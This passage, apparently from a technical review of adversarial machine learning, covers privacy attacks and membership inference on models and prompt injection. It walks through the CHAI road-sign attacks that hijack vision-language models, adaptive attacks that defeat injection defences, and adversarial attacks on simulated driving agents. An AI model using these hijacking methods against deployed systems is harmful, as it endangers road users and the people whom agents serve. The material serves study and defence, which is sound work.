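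### Attributes, typical faces and ART's modules

In attribute inference, the attacker knows most of a person's record and wants a missing value, such as whether a patient smokes. The attacker tries each possible value and checks which one best fits the model's output. This experiment needs a control that guesses the value without the model. If 80% of patients with a similar record smoke, guessing "yes" is right 80% of the time, so only a higher success rate is evidence of a leak.

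Model inversion searches for the input that gives a chosen label the highest probability. On a face recognition model, where each label is one person, the result can be a recognisable face. Tramèr and colleagues used extraction to copy a model that recognised 40 people, which took 41,216 queries, and then ran all 40 reconstructions on the copy. Earlier researchers had needed about 20,600 queries to reconstruct one face, or roughly 800,000 for all 40. Applied to the label "stop sign", the same method would produce something like a generic stop sign, which reveals nothing private.

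The Adversarial Robustness Toolbox documentation lists these attacks in separate modules:

| Module | What the attacker tries to obtain |
|---|---|
| `art.attacks.extraction` | A working copy of the model |
| `art.attacks.inference.membership_inference` | Whether a record was in the training set |
| `art.attacks.inference.attribute_inference` | A missing value in a known record |
| `art.attacks.inference.model_inversion` | A typical input for a label |
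| `art.attacks.inference.reconstruction` | A missing training record, given all the others |

One of ART's membership attacks classifies a record as training data if the model labels it correctly. Suppose a model is 100% accurate on its training data and 90% accurate on new data. On an equal mix of the two, the attack is right 55% of the time and misclassifies 90% of the new records as training data. It is useful as a baseline but is poor evidence about any individual record.

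### Membership inference on large language models

Language models are a harder target, because developers often train them on each document only once, among billions of others. Early attacks seemed to work anyway, until researchers examined how members and non-members had been chosen for the tests. In WikiMIA, a popular test set, the members were Wikipedia articles from before 2017 and the non-members were from 2023 or later. *Blind Baselines Beat Membership Inference Attacks for Foundation Models* (2024) showed that simple classifiers could tell such groups apart without access to the language model. On WikiMIA, one that used only word counts identified 94.7% of members at a false-positive rate of 5%, better than any published attack.

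*CheckMIABench* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) avoided the problem by testing a model saved partway through training. Text used in training before that point was the member group, and text used after it was the non-member group. Because the developers had shuffled the data, the groups differed only by chance. On Pythia models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters, none of six attacks did significantly better than guessing. The highest AUC, the probability that a random member gets a higher score than a random non-member, was 0.513 with a standard error of 0.013, compared with 0.5 for guessing.

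These attacks needed little computation and used no shadow models. For *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) trained more than 4,000 models of up to a billion parameters to test how well LiRA works. It beat guessing, but its AUC stayed below 0.7 when they trained each model once on the amount of data usually recommended for its size, and was only 0.553 for the largest. A 140-million-parameter model trained once on about a seventh of the recommended data reached 0.753. Training a small model twice on half the data, instead of once on all of it, also raised the AUC, from 0.620 to 0.744.

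Identifying a text as training data also doesn't mean that the model will reproduce it. Of the 1,000 texts that LiRA ranked highest in one of these experiments, 713 were in the training set. Even for the easiest of them to extract, Hayes and colleagues calculated that an attacker would need about 230,000 attempts for a 90% chance of getting the model to produce the next 50 tokens.

Researchers still disagree about what makes a fair test. In *OLMo-Detect*, Shi, Xiang and colleagues (2026) matched texts from the training data with texts outside it on wording and, where possible, on date and quality. The best of 18 attacks averaged an AUC of 0.68 on OLMo 2 models of up to 32 billion parameters, well above the near-chance results on Pythia. Much of the difference may come from the choice of texts, since curated mathematics problems were far easier to detect than other material. When Shi and colleagues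 deliberately mismatched the groups, some AUCs changed by up to 0.42. *Causal Evaluation of Membership Inference Attacks* (2026) proposes correcting for such mismatches statistically, so that researchers would not need to arrange the groups before training.

The cleanest experiment chose at random which documents to include in training. In *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence*, Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues (2026) repeated a 50-billion-token stage of OLMo 2 1B's training, inserting one document from each of 7,814 pairs of similar documents. They then compared the result with the developers' own model, which was trained on the same data except for the replaced portions. Even with this near-perfect reference, which no real attacker would have, the planned test had an AUC of 0.767 and identified only 3.8% of documents inserted once, at a false-positive rate of 1%. Documents inserted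 several times were much easier to detect, and the attack began to identify most of them somewhere between four and eight exposures.

The experiment also showed that comparing two models directly can mislead. Scientific papers that Banaei and colleagues had left out of the training data became more predictable too, because the model had trained on similar papers. This effect was larger than the extra gain from including a particular paper. An author might therefore mistake a model's better predictions across the field for proof that it had trained on their work.

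Combining many documents gives a much stronger result. With 13 matched pairs, the same experiment had an 80% chance of detecting that a collection was in the training data. *Scaling Up Membership Inference* (Puerto, Gubri and colleagues, 2024) likewise argues that the attacks work on language models only when the tester presents multiple documents. This could suit a publisher with thousands of articles, but it would also need comparable articles that the developer definitely hadn't used.

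Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024), in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained On Your Data*, object to using these tests as proof in a dispute. A convincing accusation needs a known false-positive rate, and measuring that would mean retraining the model without the disputed data. One of their alternatives is to plant a special text called a canary. Suppose an author generates 1,000 random strings, publishes one chosen at random and keeps the rest secret. If a model was not trained on the published string, there is only a 1 in 1,000 chance that this string will be more predictable to the model than all the others. That chance is the false-positive rate. The method works only if the author published the canary before the model was trained.

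### Differential privacy and its cost

Differential privacy limits how much any single record can affect a trained model. A training method M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for any two datasets D and D′ that differ in one record, and any set S of possible models,

P(M(D) is in S) ≤ e^ε · P(M(D′) is in S) + δ

Here ε measures privacy loss, not the size of a perturbation. The constant δ is a small allowance for cases where the main limit fails.

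Differential privacy limits membership inference because an attack's true-positive rate can't exceed e^ε times its false-positive rate, plus δ. With ε = 1 and a negligible δ, an attack that wrongly labels 0.1% of non-members as members can identify at most 0.27% of members. With ε = 8, the limit is 298%, so it guarantees nothing at that false-positive rate. On CIFAR-10, LiRA identified 8.4% of members at a 0.1% false-positive rate, which would be impossible if ε were below ln(84), about 4.4.

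To train a network with differential privacy, the developer computes a separate gradient for each record, shortens any that exceeds a fixed length, adds them up and adds random noise before updating the parameters. Suppose the maximum length is 1 and the noise in each parameter has a standard deviation of 1. In a network with a million parameters, the noise has a length of about 1,000. The gradients from a batch of 100 records add up to a length of at most 100, which is much smaller than the noise. With 10,000 records, the sum can reach 10,000. Differential privacy therefore needs large datasets and extra computation, and it usually still reduces accuracy somewhat. Accuracy is likely to fall most on unusual records, since the method limits what the network can learn from any one record.

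Differential privacy's guarantee covers one record, so the limit on privacy loss for a patient with ten X-rays in the dataset is about 10ε instead of ε. It also doesn't stop model extraction, because an attacker can still query a model trained with differential privacy.

### Limiting queries and outputs

Service providers can return less information with each answer. If the logistic regression in the first example rounded its probabilities to two decimal places, the attacker would recover weights of 1.95 and −0.98 instead of 2 and −1, which is close enough for most purposes. Returning only labels, without confidence values, helps more. Tramèr and colleagues then needed up to 100 times as many queries, though they still built copies that matched more than 99% of the originals' answers. But honest customers lose the confidence values too, and a hospital might use them to decide which X-rays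 a doctor should check.

Query limits work best against attacks that need many queries. An attack that needs only 113 would stay under almost any limit, and an attacker can get around a stricter one by opening several accounts. Limits are even less effective against membership inference, because most of LiRA's computation involves the attacker's own shadow models, and it can test a record with a single query to the target. Query limits also don't protect a model that anyone can download.

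## Attacks through written instructions

A language model can follow instructions in text it was only meant to analyse, so an attacker may not need gradients or access to the training data. For example, if a company uses a model to score job applications, an applicant could hide a line in a CV telling the model to approve it, and the model may do so. David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, gives this example in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (2025).

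### One channel for instructions and data

Databases have long had a similar weakness. An attacker could type part of a command into a web form, and the database would run it. Developers can prevent this by sending the command and the form's contents separately, so that the database never treats the contents as a command. David C argues that language models have no equivalent fix, because a model only predicts the next token from all the text so far, whoever wrote it. Prompt injection may therefore never be fully preventable.

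The CV is an indirect injection, because the applicant doesn't type into the prompt, as in a direct one. For a model that also accepts pictures, an indirect injection can be a sign in front of a camera. Such a vision-language model computes its answer y from a picture I and a written prompt p:

y = f_l( f_v(I), f_t(p) )

The vision encoder f_v and the text tokenizer f_t convert the picture and the prompt into lists of numbers in a shared space, which the language model f_l processes together. Words in the picture can therefore influence the answer much as words in the prompt do.

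A written instruction works through its meaning, whereas the small perturbations that FGSM and PGD compute can work without any meaning a person could recognise. Passers-by can therefore read the instruction too, and the budget ε does not indicate how strong it is, because two signs with the same colours and nearly the same L2 size could carry opposite instructions.

### How CHAI designs a sign

Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues (2025), in *CHAI*, developed an attack that puts instructions on signs for vehicles to read. CHAI stands for "command hijacking against embodied AI", where embodied AI means a model that controls a physical machine. They tested it on three tasks:

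- In the driving task, a system called DriveLM asks the model a series of questions about pictures from six cameras, then asks for an action such as "brake". The pictures come from a public collection of street scenes.
- In the landing task, a drone has to choose between an empty roof and one crowded with people, in pictures from a simulator.
- In the tracking task, a system called CloudTrack looks for a particular police car. A detector finds the cars in a simulated aerial picture, and the model decides which one fits the description.

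The models were GPT-4o, from OpenAI, and InternVL2.5 8B, which anyone can download. The attacker is assumed to have no access to the vehicle or its software, but can query the model in advance and knows the task and the developer's prompt. Knowing the prompt helps a good deal in the tracking task, where the attacker can copy the description of the police car onto another car.

The attack has two stages. In the first, a second language model proposes short commands. The experimenters paste each command onto several pictures, record how often the target model gives the answer they want, and feed the scores back to the second model to improve its later proposals. They kept ten phrases. In the second stage, a search algorithm called the cross-entropy method looks for the best combination of phrase and colours. It tries random combinations, keeps the most successful and then samples similar ones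 more often. For example, a simple version might start by choosing each of four ranges of background colour 25% of the time. If 6 of the 10 best signs had a dark green background, it would choose dark green 60% of the time in the next round.

Each sign has to work on several pictures, for the same reason a printed patch does. According to the paper, CHAI also optimises font, size and placement, but the paper lists only wording and colour as variables for these experiments.

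### What the signs did

The table shows the percentage of pictures for which the model gave the attacker's chosen answer. SceneTAP is an earlier attack that plans a separate piece of text for each picture and doesn't refine it.

| Task | Model | No attack | SceneTAP | CHAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Driving | GPT-4o | 6.2 | 55.7 | 81.8 |
| Driving | InternVL | 29.4 | 47.7 | 54.7 |
| Landing | GPT-4o | 0.0 | 6.3 | 68.1 |
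| Landing | InternVL | 15.5 | 26.5 | 66.4 |
| Tracking | GPT-4o | 0.0 | 77.0 | 95.5 |
| Tracking | InternVL | 14.5 | 82.5 | 92.5 |

A revised version of the paper gives slightly different figures for GPT-4o, 72.8% for landing and 92.0% for tracking.

The "no attack" column matters because these models can answer the same question differently each time. InternVL gave the attacker's chosen driving answer for 29.4% of the pictures when there was no sign. CHAI raised this to 54.7%, an increase of only about 25 percentage points. The stated uncertainty on the CHAI figure is 13 points either way, so its lead over SceneTAP in that row could easily be chance. The results for GPT-4o are much clearer.

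The signs also worked on images that the search had never used, fooling GPT-4o 81.9% of the time in the driving task, 71.4% in landing and 95.5% in tracking. A landing sign designed for a single image succeeded 84.4% of the time on that image but only 48.4% on new ones. Adding artificial rain lowered the success rate against GPT-4o to about 80% in tracking and barely changed it in landing.

To separate the effects of wording and colour, Burbano and colleagues ran the attack with only one of the two optimised. These percentages are for GPT-4o, and the driving row covers only attempts to make the car proceed.

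| Task | Optimised colours, weaker wording | Optimised wording, plain colours | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driving | 58.3 | 66.2 | 84.2 |
| Landing | 6.3 | 25.5 | 72.8 |
| Tracking | 0.0 | 86.5 | 92.0 |

Wording mattered more than colour in every task, but in the landing task better colours nearly tripled the success rate. Ismail's *Research Shows How Self-Driving AI Can Be Hijacked* (2026) describes a street scene in which the word "Proceed" failed in black on neon green but worked in yellow on a darker green. The reason is unknown. In UC Santa Cruz's *Misleading text in the physical world can hijack AI-enabled robots* (2026), Alvaro Cardenas, one of the project's leaders, calls the models a black box that gives different answers at different times.

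Signs in Chinese, in Spanish and in a mix of Spanish and English also made the model select a left turn across a crossing with pedestrians on it. An attacker could use another language to make a sign less obvious to bystanders. Burbano and colleagues present these as individual examples, which don't show how reliably such signs work.

A conventional patch of coloured pixels did much worse. The researchers optimised it for the landing task using full access to a third model, LLaVA. It succeeded 10% of the time when it covered 5.5% of the picture and 40% of the time when it covered 64%. They suggest that the model's step-by-step reasoning makes it harder to force a particular answer with meaningless pixels, whereas a written command can mislead the reasoning. That is plausible, but they didn't test the patch on GPT-4o or InternVL, so the comparison isn't like for like.

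### From a hallway to a production car

Burbano and colleagues printed some of the signs and tested them on a small robotic car in a university hallway. They parked a second robot in front of the car, so the correct answer was "stop". Without a sign, GPT-4o's answer was to go forward 4.3% of the time. That rate rose to 87.8% with a sign on the second robot and 92.5% with a sign placed to one side. For InternVL, the corresponding rates were 17.4%, 54.3% and 42.1%. The researchers varied the lighting and the positions of the robot and the sign. The percentages appear to count the models' answers to photographs from the car's camera, not collisions.

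In one case GPT-4o's output included a warning that moving forward could cause a crash, but concluded from the sign that it was safe. The model had detected the obstacle and given the sign more weight, whereas a fooled detector might have missed the obstacle.

The drone experiment included a closed-loop simulation. Without a sign, the drone landed on the clear roof every time. With a sign on the roof that had debris, it landed there in 92% of runs. The sign changed where the simulated drone landed as well as what the model wrote, though only in one scene and on one flight path.

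None of this involved a production car. GPT-4o and InternVL are general-purpose models, and Burbano and colleagues did not establish whether training for driving, or on attacked pictures, would help them resist such attacks. A source at a self-driving company told Ismail in February 2026 that vision-language models hadn't yet had sole control of a production car. Mobileye, which supplies driving systems to carmakers, said the attack would be a concern only if a car relied entirely on one such model for sensing and control. Its own systems combine several models with separate safety checks. For example, they can decide whether to brake by majority vote among camera, radar and lidar, which measures distance with lasers.

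Mobileye has a commercial interest in that answer, but the reasoning is sound for a sign that directs a car into an obstacle, because written text doesn't affect radar. It is weaker for a sign that directs a car the wrong way up an empty one-way street, where the car would need a map or a record of what other drivers did to detect the mistake. Mobileye says it has both and would give less weight to a new sign that other cars had ignored.

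The model can't simply ignore text, because a car has to obey road signs and sometimes a worker holding up a board. Requiring proof of who wrote an instruction could work for a household robot with a few known users. Burbano and colleagues point out that it would fail on a public street, where a legitimate instruction may come from a stranger.

### Defences against an attacker who adapts

Like earlier defences for image classifiers, many prompt-injection defences have failed against attacks adapted to them. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tested 12 published defences against jailbreaks or prompt injection. In their original evaluations, most had attack success rates near zero. Attacks adapted to each defence succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them. Against two defences that use the prompt itself to emphasise the user's request, a fixed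 set of attacks succeeded as little as 1% of the time, while an adaptive search succeeded more than 95% of the time. *Beyond Pattern Matching* (2026) cites a separate evaluation in which adaptive attacks beat all eight indirect-injection defences tested, with success rates above 50%.

Skilled people still routinely outperform automated attacks on language models, whereas an automatic method such as PGD breaks image defences far more effectively than a person could. An attacker can change a pixel slightly in the direction of its gradient, but text consists of separate tokens, and replacing one can change the meaning completely. Nasr and colleagues therefore also ran a competition with more than 500 participants.

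The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) found a similar gap in January 2025 when it tested an agent, a model that can use tools such as email. CAISI's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* reports that the strongest existing attack succeeded 11% of the time, compared with 81% for the strongest attack written for that model. On five selected tasks, the average success rate rose from 57% to 80% when the testers made 25 attempts instead of one. If each attempt at each task had a 57% chance of success, the average after 25 attempts would be close to 100%, so some of the tasks must have been much harder to hijack than others.

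That agent used a 2024 model. In a later competition, more than 400 people attacked 13 leading models, and CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* reports that every model failed at least once. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) reports that 0.5% to 8.5% of attempts succeeded, depending on the model. These rates aren't comparable with the 81%, because they include participants' early failures, while the 81% is for a finished attack. More capable models weren't consistently safer. Attacks that worked on the most resistant models often worked on less resistant ones, but rarely the other way round.

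OpenAI trains a model to find injections and then trains its browser agent to resist them. But the company says in *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) that the problem is unlikely ever to be fully solved. It advises users to keep the agent logged out of accounts it doesn't need and to check carefully before confirming a purchase or an email.

### Limiting what a hijacked model can do

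If developers can't stop a model from obeying text it shouldn't, they can still limit the damage. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (2025) proposes that once an agent has read untrusted material, that material must be unable to trigger any harmful action. David C recommends a version of this rule in which a model processing someone's text has only that person's privileges. An assistant reading a stranger's email could then do only what the stranger could.

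One way to apply the rule is to use two models. A privileged model sees the user's request and can use tools but never reads the untrusted text. A quarantined model reads the text but has no tools. If the user asks for a summary of an email to go to a colleague, the process might run as follows:

1. The privileged model plans the steps and asks the quarantined one for a summary.
2. The quarantined model writes it, and ordinary software stores it under a label such as `summary1`.
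3. The privileged model tells the software to send `summary1` to the colleague, without seeing what it contains.

An instruction hidden in the email can make the summary false, but it can't change the recipient, because the model that chooses the recipient never reads the email. This two-model scheme doesn't easily fit an agent that has to read a message before deciding what to do next. *Preventing Prompt Injection with Type-Directed Privilege Separation* (2025) accepts that such isolation prevents injection, but says its standard form suits only a limited range of tasks and proposes an extension to cover more.

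Another option is to check the output with ordinary code. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) tested nine defence configurations against an adaptive attacker that tried to make a model reveal secrets. Every defence that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed. A filter in the application's code, which checked each reply before the user saw it, let no secrets through in 15,000 attacks. This result is impressive, but the developer knew what the filter had to block, and code can't as easily recognise a wrong decision to turn left, for example.

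All these measures are hard to apply to driving, because a road sign is untrusted text that is supposed to affect what the car does. A carmaker could have a separate model read signs and return only a value from a fixed list, such as "stop" or "speed limit 50". A poster reading "Proceed" would then have no effect, but a forged stop sign would still stop the car, and the car could no longer follow an improvised notice at an accident.

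### What ART can simulate

ART has no prompt-injection attack, but it could reproduce part of the CHAI study. With a custom estimator that supplies gradients, an experimenter could optimise the kind of coloured patch that Burbano and colleagues used for comparison, and use ART's random rotations and brightness changes to prepare it for printing. They could also wrap a vision-language model as a function that takes a picture and returns "stop" or "proceed", then run HopSkipJump on it. The results might be poor, because a model that varies its answers has no fixed boundary for the attack to follow.

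Either way, ART would be changing pixels. It has no built-in search over phrases, which accounted for most of CHAI's success, so Burbano and colleagues used Scenic and VerifAI to search over wording and colours. ART also does not represent an agent's tools and privileges. Testing whether a hidden instruction in an email can make an assistant send files to a stranger requires a simulated office with working tools, such as AgentDojo, the open-source framework that CAISI used for its 2025 tests.

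## Attacks in driving simulators

A closed-loop simulation shows whether the car corrects an error over the next few pictures or makes it worse, which a test on still pictures cannot show. Suppose a car travels at 10 metres a second and its camera takes 20 pictures a second. If one altered picture turns the car 2 degrees away from its lane, the car moves less than 2 centimetres sideways before the next picture, when the network can correct the heading. If the attack keeps the car on that heading for two seconds, it moves 70 centimetres sideways. The camera then has an off-centre view of the road, which may have been rare in the network's training data, so more errors become likely.

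Lopez Pellicer, Angelov and Suri warn in *Securing (Vision-Based) Autonomous Systems* that an error in perception can grow as it passes through planning and control, and that static benchmarks rarely capture this.

### ART in the CARLA simulator

*Attacks and Faults Injection in Self-Driving Agents on the Carla Simulator* describes an experiment in which Piazzesi, Hong and Ceccarelli, of the University of Florence, used ART to attack a simulated car at every step of its journey. CARLA is an open-source simulator with streets, traffic, pedestrians and weather. The driving program, or agent, was Learning by Cheating, which uses a single front camera. Its control loop has four stages:

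1. CARLA supplies a colour picture of 384 by 160 pixels and the car's speed.
2. A neural network takes these and a route command, such as "turn left", and predicts waypoints, the points the car should pass through.
3. A conventional controller converts the waypoints into steering, throttle and braking.
4. CARLA moves the car and the loop starts again.

The attack came between the camera and the network. Piazzesi, Hong and Ceccarelli wrapped the network in ART's `PyTorchClassifier` and added two lines to the agent's code:

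```python
_rgb = self.attack.generate(rgb.cpu())
rgb = torch.FloatTensor(_rgb)
```

At first this crashed because ART passes only an image to the model, and the network also needs the speed and the route command. They fixed it by having the network read both values from global variables.

The researchers used four attacks from ART: BIM, HopSkipJump, NewtonFool and Spatial Transformation. NewtonFool follows the gradient to lower the model's probability for its original label. Spatial Transformation rotates and shifts the picture to find a small movement that changes the label. The agent drove each of four routes 30 times under each attack and 30 times without one, making 120 runs per condition. A run ended at the first collision, or when the car had taken longer than the route would take at an average of 10 km/h.

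| Attack | Settings | Completed | Collisions | Red lights ignored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 96 | 19 | 28 of 417 |
| Spatial Transformation | One shift (maximum 80%), one rotation (maximum 160°) | 97 | 18 | 26 of 420 |
| HopSkipJump | L2 norm, 10 iterations | 62 | 56 | 162 of 339 |
| NewtonFool | 10 iterations, η = 0.01 | 20 | 99 | 156 of 227 |
| BIM | ε = 0.2, steps of 0.1, 20 iterations | 0 | 120 | None reached |

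Under BIM, the car immediately turned right and left the road in every run. HopSkipJump made the waypoints change direction constantly, and the car sometimes ran wide on bends. The effect of HopSkipJump depended heavily on the route. On a short route with one turn, in the town where the agent had trained, the car completed 27 of 30 runs with or without the attack. On a longer route in an unfamiliar town, it completed 15 runs without the attack and 4 with it.

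### What the ART experiment leaves open

The experiment had no random-noise control. BIM's budget of 0.2 lets each pixel change by up to 51 brightness levels, more than six times the usual 8, and random noise of that size might also have forced the car off the road. The agent was fragile in other ways too. In a separate test, Piazzesi and colleagues set one random neuron in each convolutional layer to a random value between −100 and 100, and all 20 runs ended in a collision.

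A second problem is that these attacks target classifiers, whereas Learning by Cheating returns coordinates. The paper doesn't explain what counted as a label. If ART treated the largest number in the output as the label, an attack succeeded whenever a different number became the largest, whether the planned path moved by a few centimetres or several metres. An attack that maximised the car's distance from its lane might do more harm with a smaller perturbation.

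The Spatial Transformation result suggests that something like this happened. A camera picture rotated by 160 degrees would be useless for driving, yet the car drove as well as it did without an attack. The search had only one shift and one rotation to try, so it probably found nothing that changed the "label" and returned most pictures unaltered. The result therefore isn't good evidence that the agent can cope with rotated pictures.

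The attacker also needs control of the camera feed. Piazzesi and colleagues acknowledge that this would take severe physical hacking of the vehicle, because cables usually connect the sensors to the computer. Someone with that much access could send the network a recording of a different road instead. The attack is also slow, because HopSkipJump can query the network well over a thousand times for one picture. The simulated car waits for the attack to finish, but a real one would keep moving.

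### Patches in the simulated street

Piazzesi and colleagues left out printed patches because adding them would have required editing the objects in the simulated town. *Demo* (2024), a short paper by Lan, Choong and colleagues, presented CARLA-A3, a toolkit for adding such patches. It generates an adversarial pattern, renders it on an object such as a stop sign, sets the weather and runs an object detector on the resulting images. The demonstrations compared patches from four attack methods in the same scene, and clean and adversarial stop signs in different weather. CARLA-A3 measures only the detector's performance, so it can show that rain weakens a patch but not whether a car stops. *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Object Detection in Autonomous Driving* (2026) also used CARLA to test patches against detectors, placing them on trucks because the patches needed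 a flat surface.

In *Attacking Autonomous Driving Agents with Adversarial Machine Learning*, Wong, Li and colleagues (2025) attacked three complete agents from a public CARLA competition (TCP, NEAT and Rails) without changing the agents' code. The attacker knew the parameters of the camera model but nothing about the rest of the agent, and could place one fixed patch in the scene.

One patch, on a straight road, was meant to stop the car. For an agent that predicts waypoints, the attack pulled them all towards the car's current position, leaving a planned path of almost no length. The attack worked against all three agents. TCP drove normally past a patch of random noise and past one that the researchers had optimised without allowing for the simulator's lighting. Three repetitions gave the same results. However, Wong and colleagues had switched off CARLA's lighting effects on the patch,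 so it didn't fade in bright sun as a printed one might.

Patches meant to steer the car failed. They changed the direction that the models in TCP and NEAT predicted but hardly changed the steering commands. Both agents have a rule to steer towards the next GPS target when the predicted waypoints point too far from it. Even when the researchers replaced the model's prediction with a constant left turn, the cars stayed in their lanes. With the rule disabled, TCP left its lane when it drove past the patch. NEAT still stayed in its lane, probably because its controller smoothed out the error.

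Wong and colleagues calculate that the GPS rule alone makes steering attacks on TCP impossible in at least 30% of locations in the simulated town. The driving tests covered only two of the town's locations, but they show that an attack can control a model's output without controlling the car. No comparable rule cancelled the command to stop. A car that stops for no reason may be less dangerous than one that swerves into oncoming traffic, though other drivers could still hit it.

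Attack success rates can also mislead when researchers test planners, the models that choose a car's path. *Off the Rails* (2026) tested patches on four planners using recorded drives. On one recording, an optimised patch doubled the collision rate of two planners, from 16.7% to 33.3%. A random texture didn't change any planner's collision rate, yet by the paper's measure it had a 100% attack success rate against one of them. The optimised patch was much weaker in the wider test, where it lowered the driving score of one of the two planners whose collision rate had doubled by at most 3.3%.

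### From a missed sign to a missed stop

Wang, Luo and colleagues (2023), in *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?*, tested whether published stop sign attacks would make a car run the sign. They printed full-size signs, including one from a later version of the Eykholt attack that targets object detectors, and filmed them on a real road from 45 metres down to 4. They measured how often four detectors missed each sign in each stretch of road, and dropped detections at the same rates in a simulator. The simulated car used tracking, planning and control methods from existing driving systems.

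None of the attacks caused a violation at 25, 30 or 35 mph, even though the best had an average success rate of 71.2% against its detector. That average is misleading because the detector, YOLO v2, never found even the clean sign from more than 20 metres away, and those failures were counted as successes for the attack. Averaged over the same distances, YOLO v2 missed the clean sign 66.4% of the time. Eykholt and colleagues' formula for classifiers, which counts only pictures that the model classifies correctly without the attack, would have excluded these misses.

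The other attacks made detectors miss signs they would normally find, but mostly when the signs were too far from the car for the misses to matter. A car's tracker links detections from one image to the next. With the settings of Apollo, Baidu's driving system, the tracker registers an object after four detections in a row and drops it after six misses in a row. The detector can therefore briefly miss a registered sign without affecting the car.

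The car also has to register the sign while it can still stop. At 35 mph, or 15.6 metres a second, a car that brakes at 6 metres per second squared needs

v² ÷ 2a = 15.6² ÷ 12 ≈ 20 metres

At 20 pictures a second, the car's camera takes about six pictures as the car travels from 25 to 20 metres away from the sign. In a test of one published attack, the detector YOLO v5 still found the sign in 88.2% of the pictures from that stretch. At that rate, the chance of four detections in a row among six pictures is about 75%, and detections from further away increase the chance. The car would therefore register the sign in time in most runs.

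Wang and colleagues redesigned the attacks around these distances, concentrating on the stretch from where the detector normally first finds the sign to where the car must brake. They also matched the sizes of the training signs to a real approach, in which the sign looks small most of the time. For YOLO v5, the detection rate between 20 and 25 metres fell to 6.6%, which makes the chance of four detections in a row about 1 in 18,000. The car ran the sign in all ten runs at 35 mph. The detector found the sign in every picture between 5 and 10 metres away, but by then it was too late to stop.

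Slower cars were much safer. At 25 mph, the car always stopped because its braking distance is only about 10 metres and the redesigned patch rarely worked that close. A version with a smoother pattern worked better at short range and caused one violation in ten runs.

The finding that published attacks cause no violations also depends on the car's settings. When Wang and colleagues varied the tracker and the braking strength at 35 mph, the original YOLO v5 attack caused violations in 18% of runs on average, and in 50% with one combination of the two.

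They also adapted a patterned T-shirt that hides pedestrians from detectors. The simulated car hit the pedestrian in about 82% of runs with their version and 47% with the original. Without results for an ordinary shirt, it's hard to tell how many of these collisions the pattern caused. The car in these experiments also had no second sensor to check the camera against.

### Independent sensors and emergency brakes

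A separate sensor protects a car only if the attack can't affect that sensor and the car acts on its data. Chen, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Interventions against Adversarial Patches in an Open-Source Driver Assistance System*, tested this with OpenPilot, software that steers a car and controls its speed while a driver supervises. They added errors directly to the network's output instead of displaying patches, and matched the size of the errors to those earlier patches had caused. One error made the vehicle ahead seem up to 38 metres further away, and the other changed the curve the car was meant to follow. Every run without safeguards ended in an accident. The table shows the percentage of accidents that each safeguard prevented.

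| Safeguard | False distance | False curve | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency braking using the attacked data | 19 | 40 | 26 |
| Emergency braking using an independent sensor | 100 | 41 | 42 |
| Driver who reacts in 2.5 seconds | 40 | 48 | 69 |
| Driver, independent braking and limits on commands | 100 | 53 | 52 |

Emergency braking depends on the time to collision, which is the distance to the vehicle ahead divided by the closing speed. Suppose a car travelling at 50 mph is 20 metres behind one travelling at 30 mph. The closing speed is 8.9 metres a second, so they will collide in 2.2 seconds. If the attack adds 38 metres to the measured distance, the calculated time is 6.5 seconds. At 50 mph, the simulated system starts braking only when the time is below 5.9 seconds, so it does not brake. If another sensor supplied the true distance, the system would already be braking at full force.

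False curves were harder to deal with because braking doesn't steer the car back into its lane. When both errors were present, adding emergency braking and command limits lowered the driver's success rate from 69% to 52%. Chen and colleagues attribute this mainly to the braking system, which had priority over the driver and interfered with attempts to steer. Drivers who reacted in one second prevented 78% of the false-curve accidents, compared with 40% for those who took 3.5 seconds.

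These results are for attacks that have already fooled the network, so they don't show how often a patch would cause an accident. OpenPilot also crashed in 12 of 120 runs without an attack, and 10 of those crashes happened when the vehicle ahead suddenly braked to a stop.

An unaffected lidar sensor doesn't always protect a driving agent from attacks on its cameras. In *AD²*, Sahu, Hazra and colleagues (2026) attacked two CARLA agents, Transfuser and Interfuser, that combine cameras with lidar. The attacks altered only the camera images, by blurring them, adding coloured strips or inserting faint patterns that a detector mistakes for objects. The attacker couldn't query the agents. The driving score fell by up to 99%, and they report that attacking the images only at intervals was enough to cause catastrophic failures. Training a network on both sensors together doesn't necessarily make it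 rely on the lidar when the two disagree.

The driving score is the percentage of the route completed, multiplied by a penalty factor for each offence. A car that covers 80% of the route and hits two other vehicles scores 80 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 28.8. A car that stops permanently after 1% of the route scores 1 even if it hits nothing, so a 99% drop in the score doesn't necessarily mean the car crashed. The tests also used only one route, which was 1,130 metres long.

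Some cars may also receive sensor data from other vehicles, which an attacker could falsify. *From Stealthy Data Fabrication to Unsafe Driving* (2026) simulated this in CARLA with a car that tracks other vehicles and predicts their movements. False data that shifted another vehicle's apparent position by no more than half a metre caused needless braking on 9 of 12 roads. In another scenario, false data made a stopped vehicle that slightly blocked the lane appear to be out of the way. The car braked late in 4 of 10 cases. In the worst case, it was still travelling at 22 km/h a tenth of a second before impact. Tracking didn't filter out the error because the false positions were plausible and consistent over time.

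### Patches that respond to the car

Unlike a fixed patch, a patch on a screen can change when the victim's car corrects its course. In *Beyond Crash* (2026), the attacker drives in front of the victim with such a screen on the back of the vehicle. A rear-facing camera tracks the victim's movement, and software changes the patch to keep the car on the attacker's route. The attacker obeys traffic lights and stop signs, so the victim does too. In simulation, this led the victim to the attacker's chosen destination on 34 of 39 routes. A car that checked its direction against GPS targets, as TCP does, would probably be harder to misdirect.

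## Physical tests on signs, sensors and production cars

Researchers usually can't read or change the software in a production car, as they can in a simulated one, so they have to drive the car past an altered sign to find out how it responds. The first physical attacks on road signs were tested with a camera and classifiers that the researchers had trained themselves, rather than with production cars.

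### Stop signs and the argument over distance

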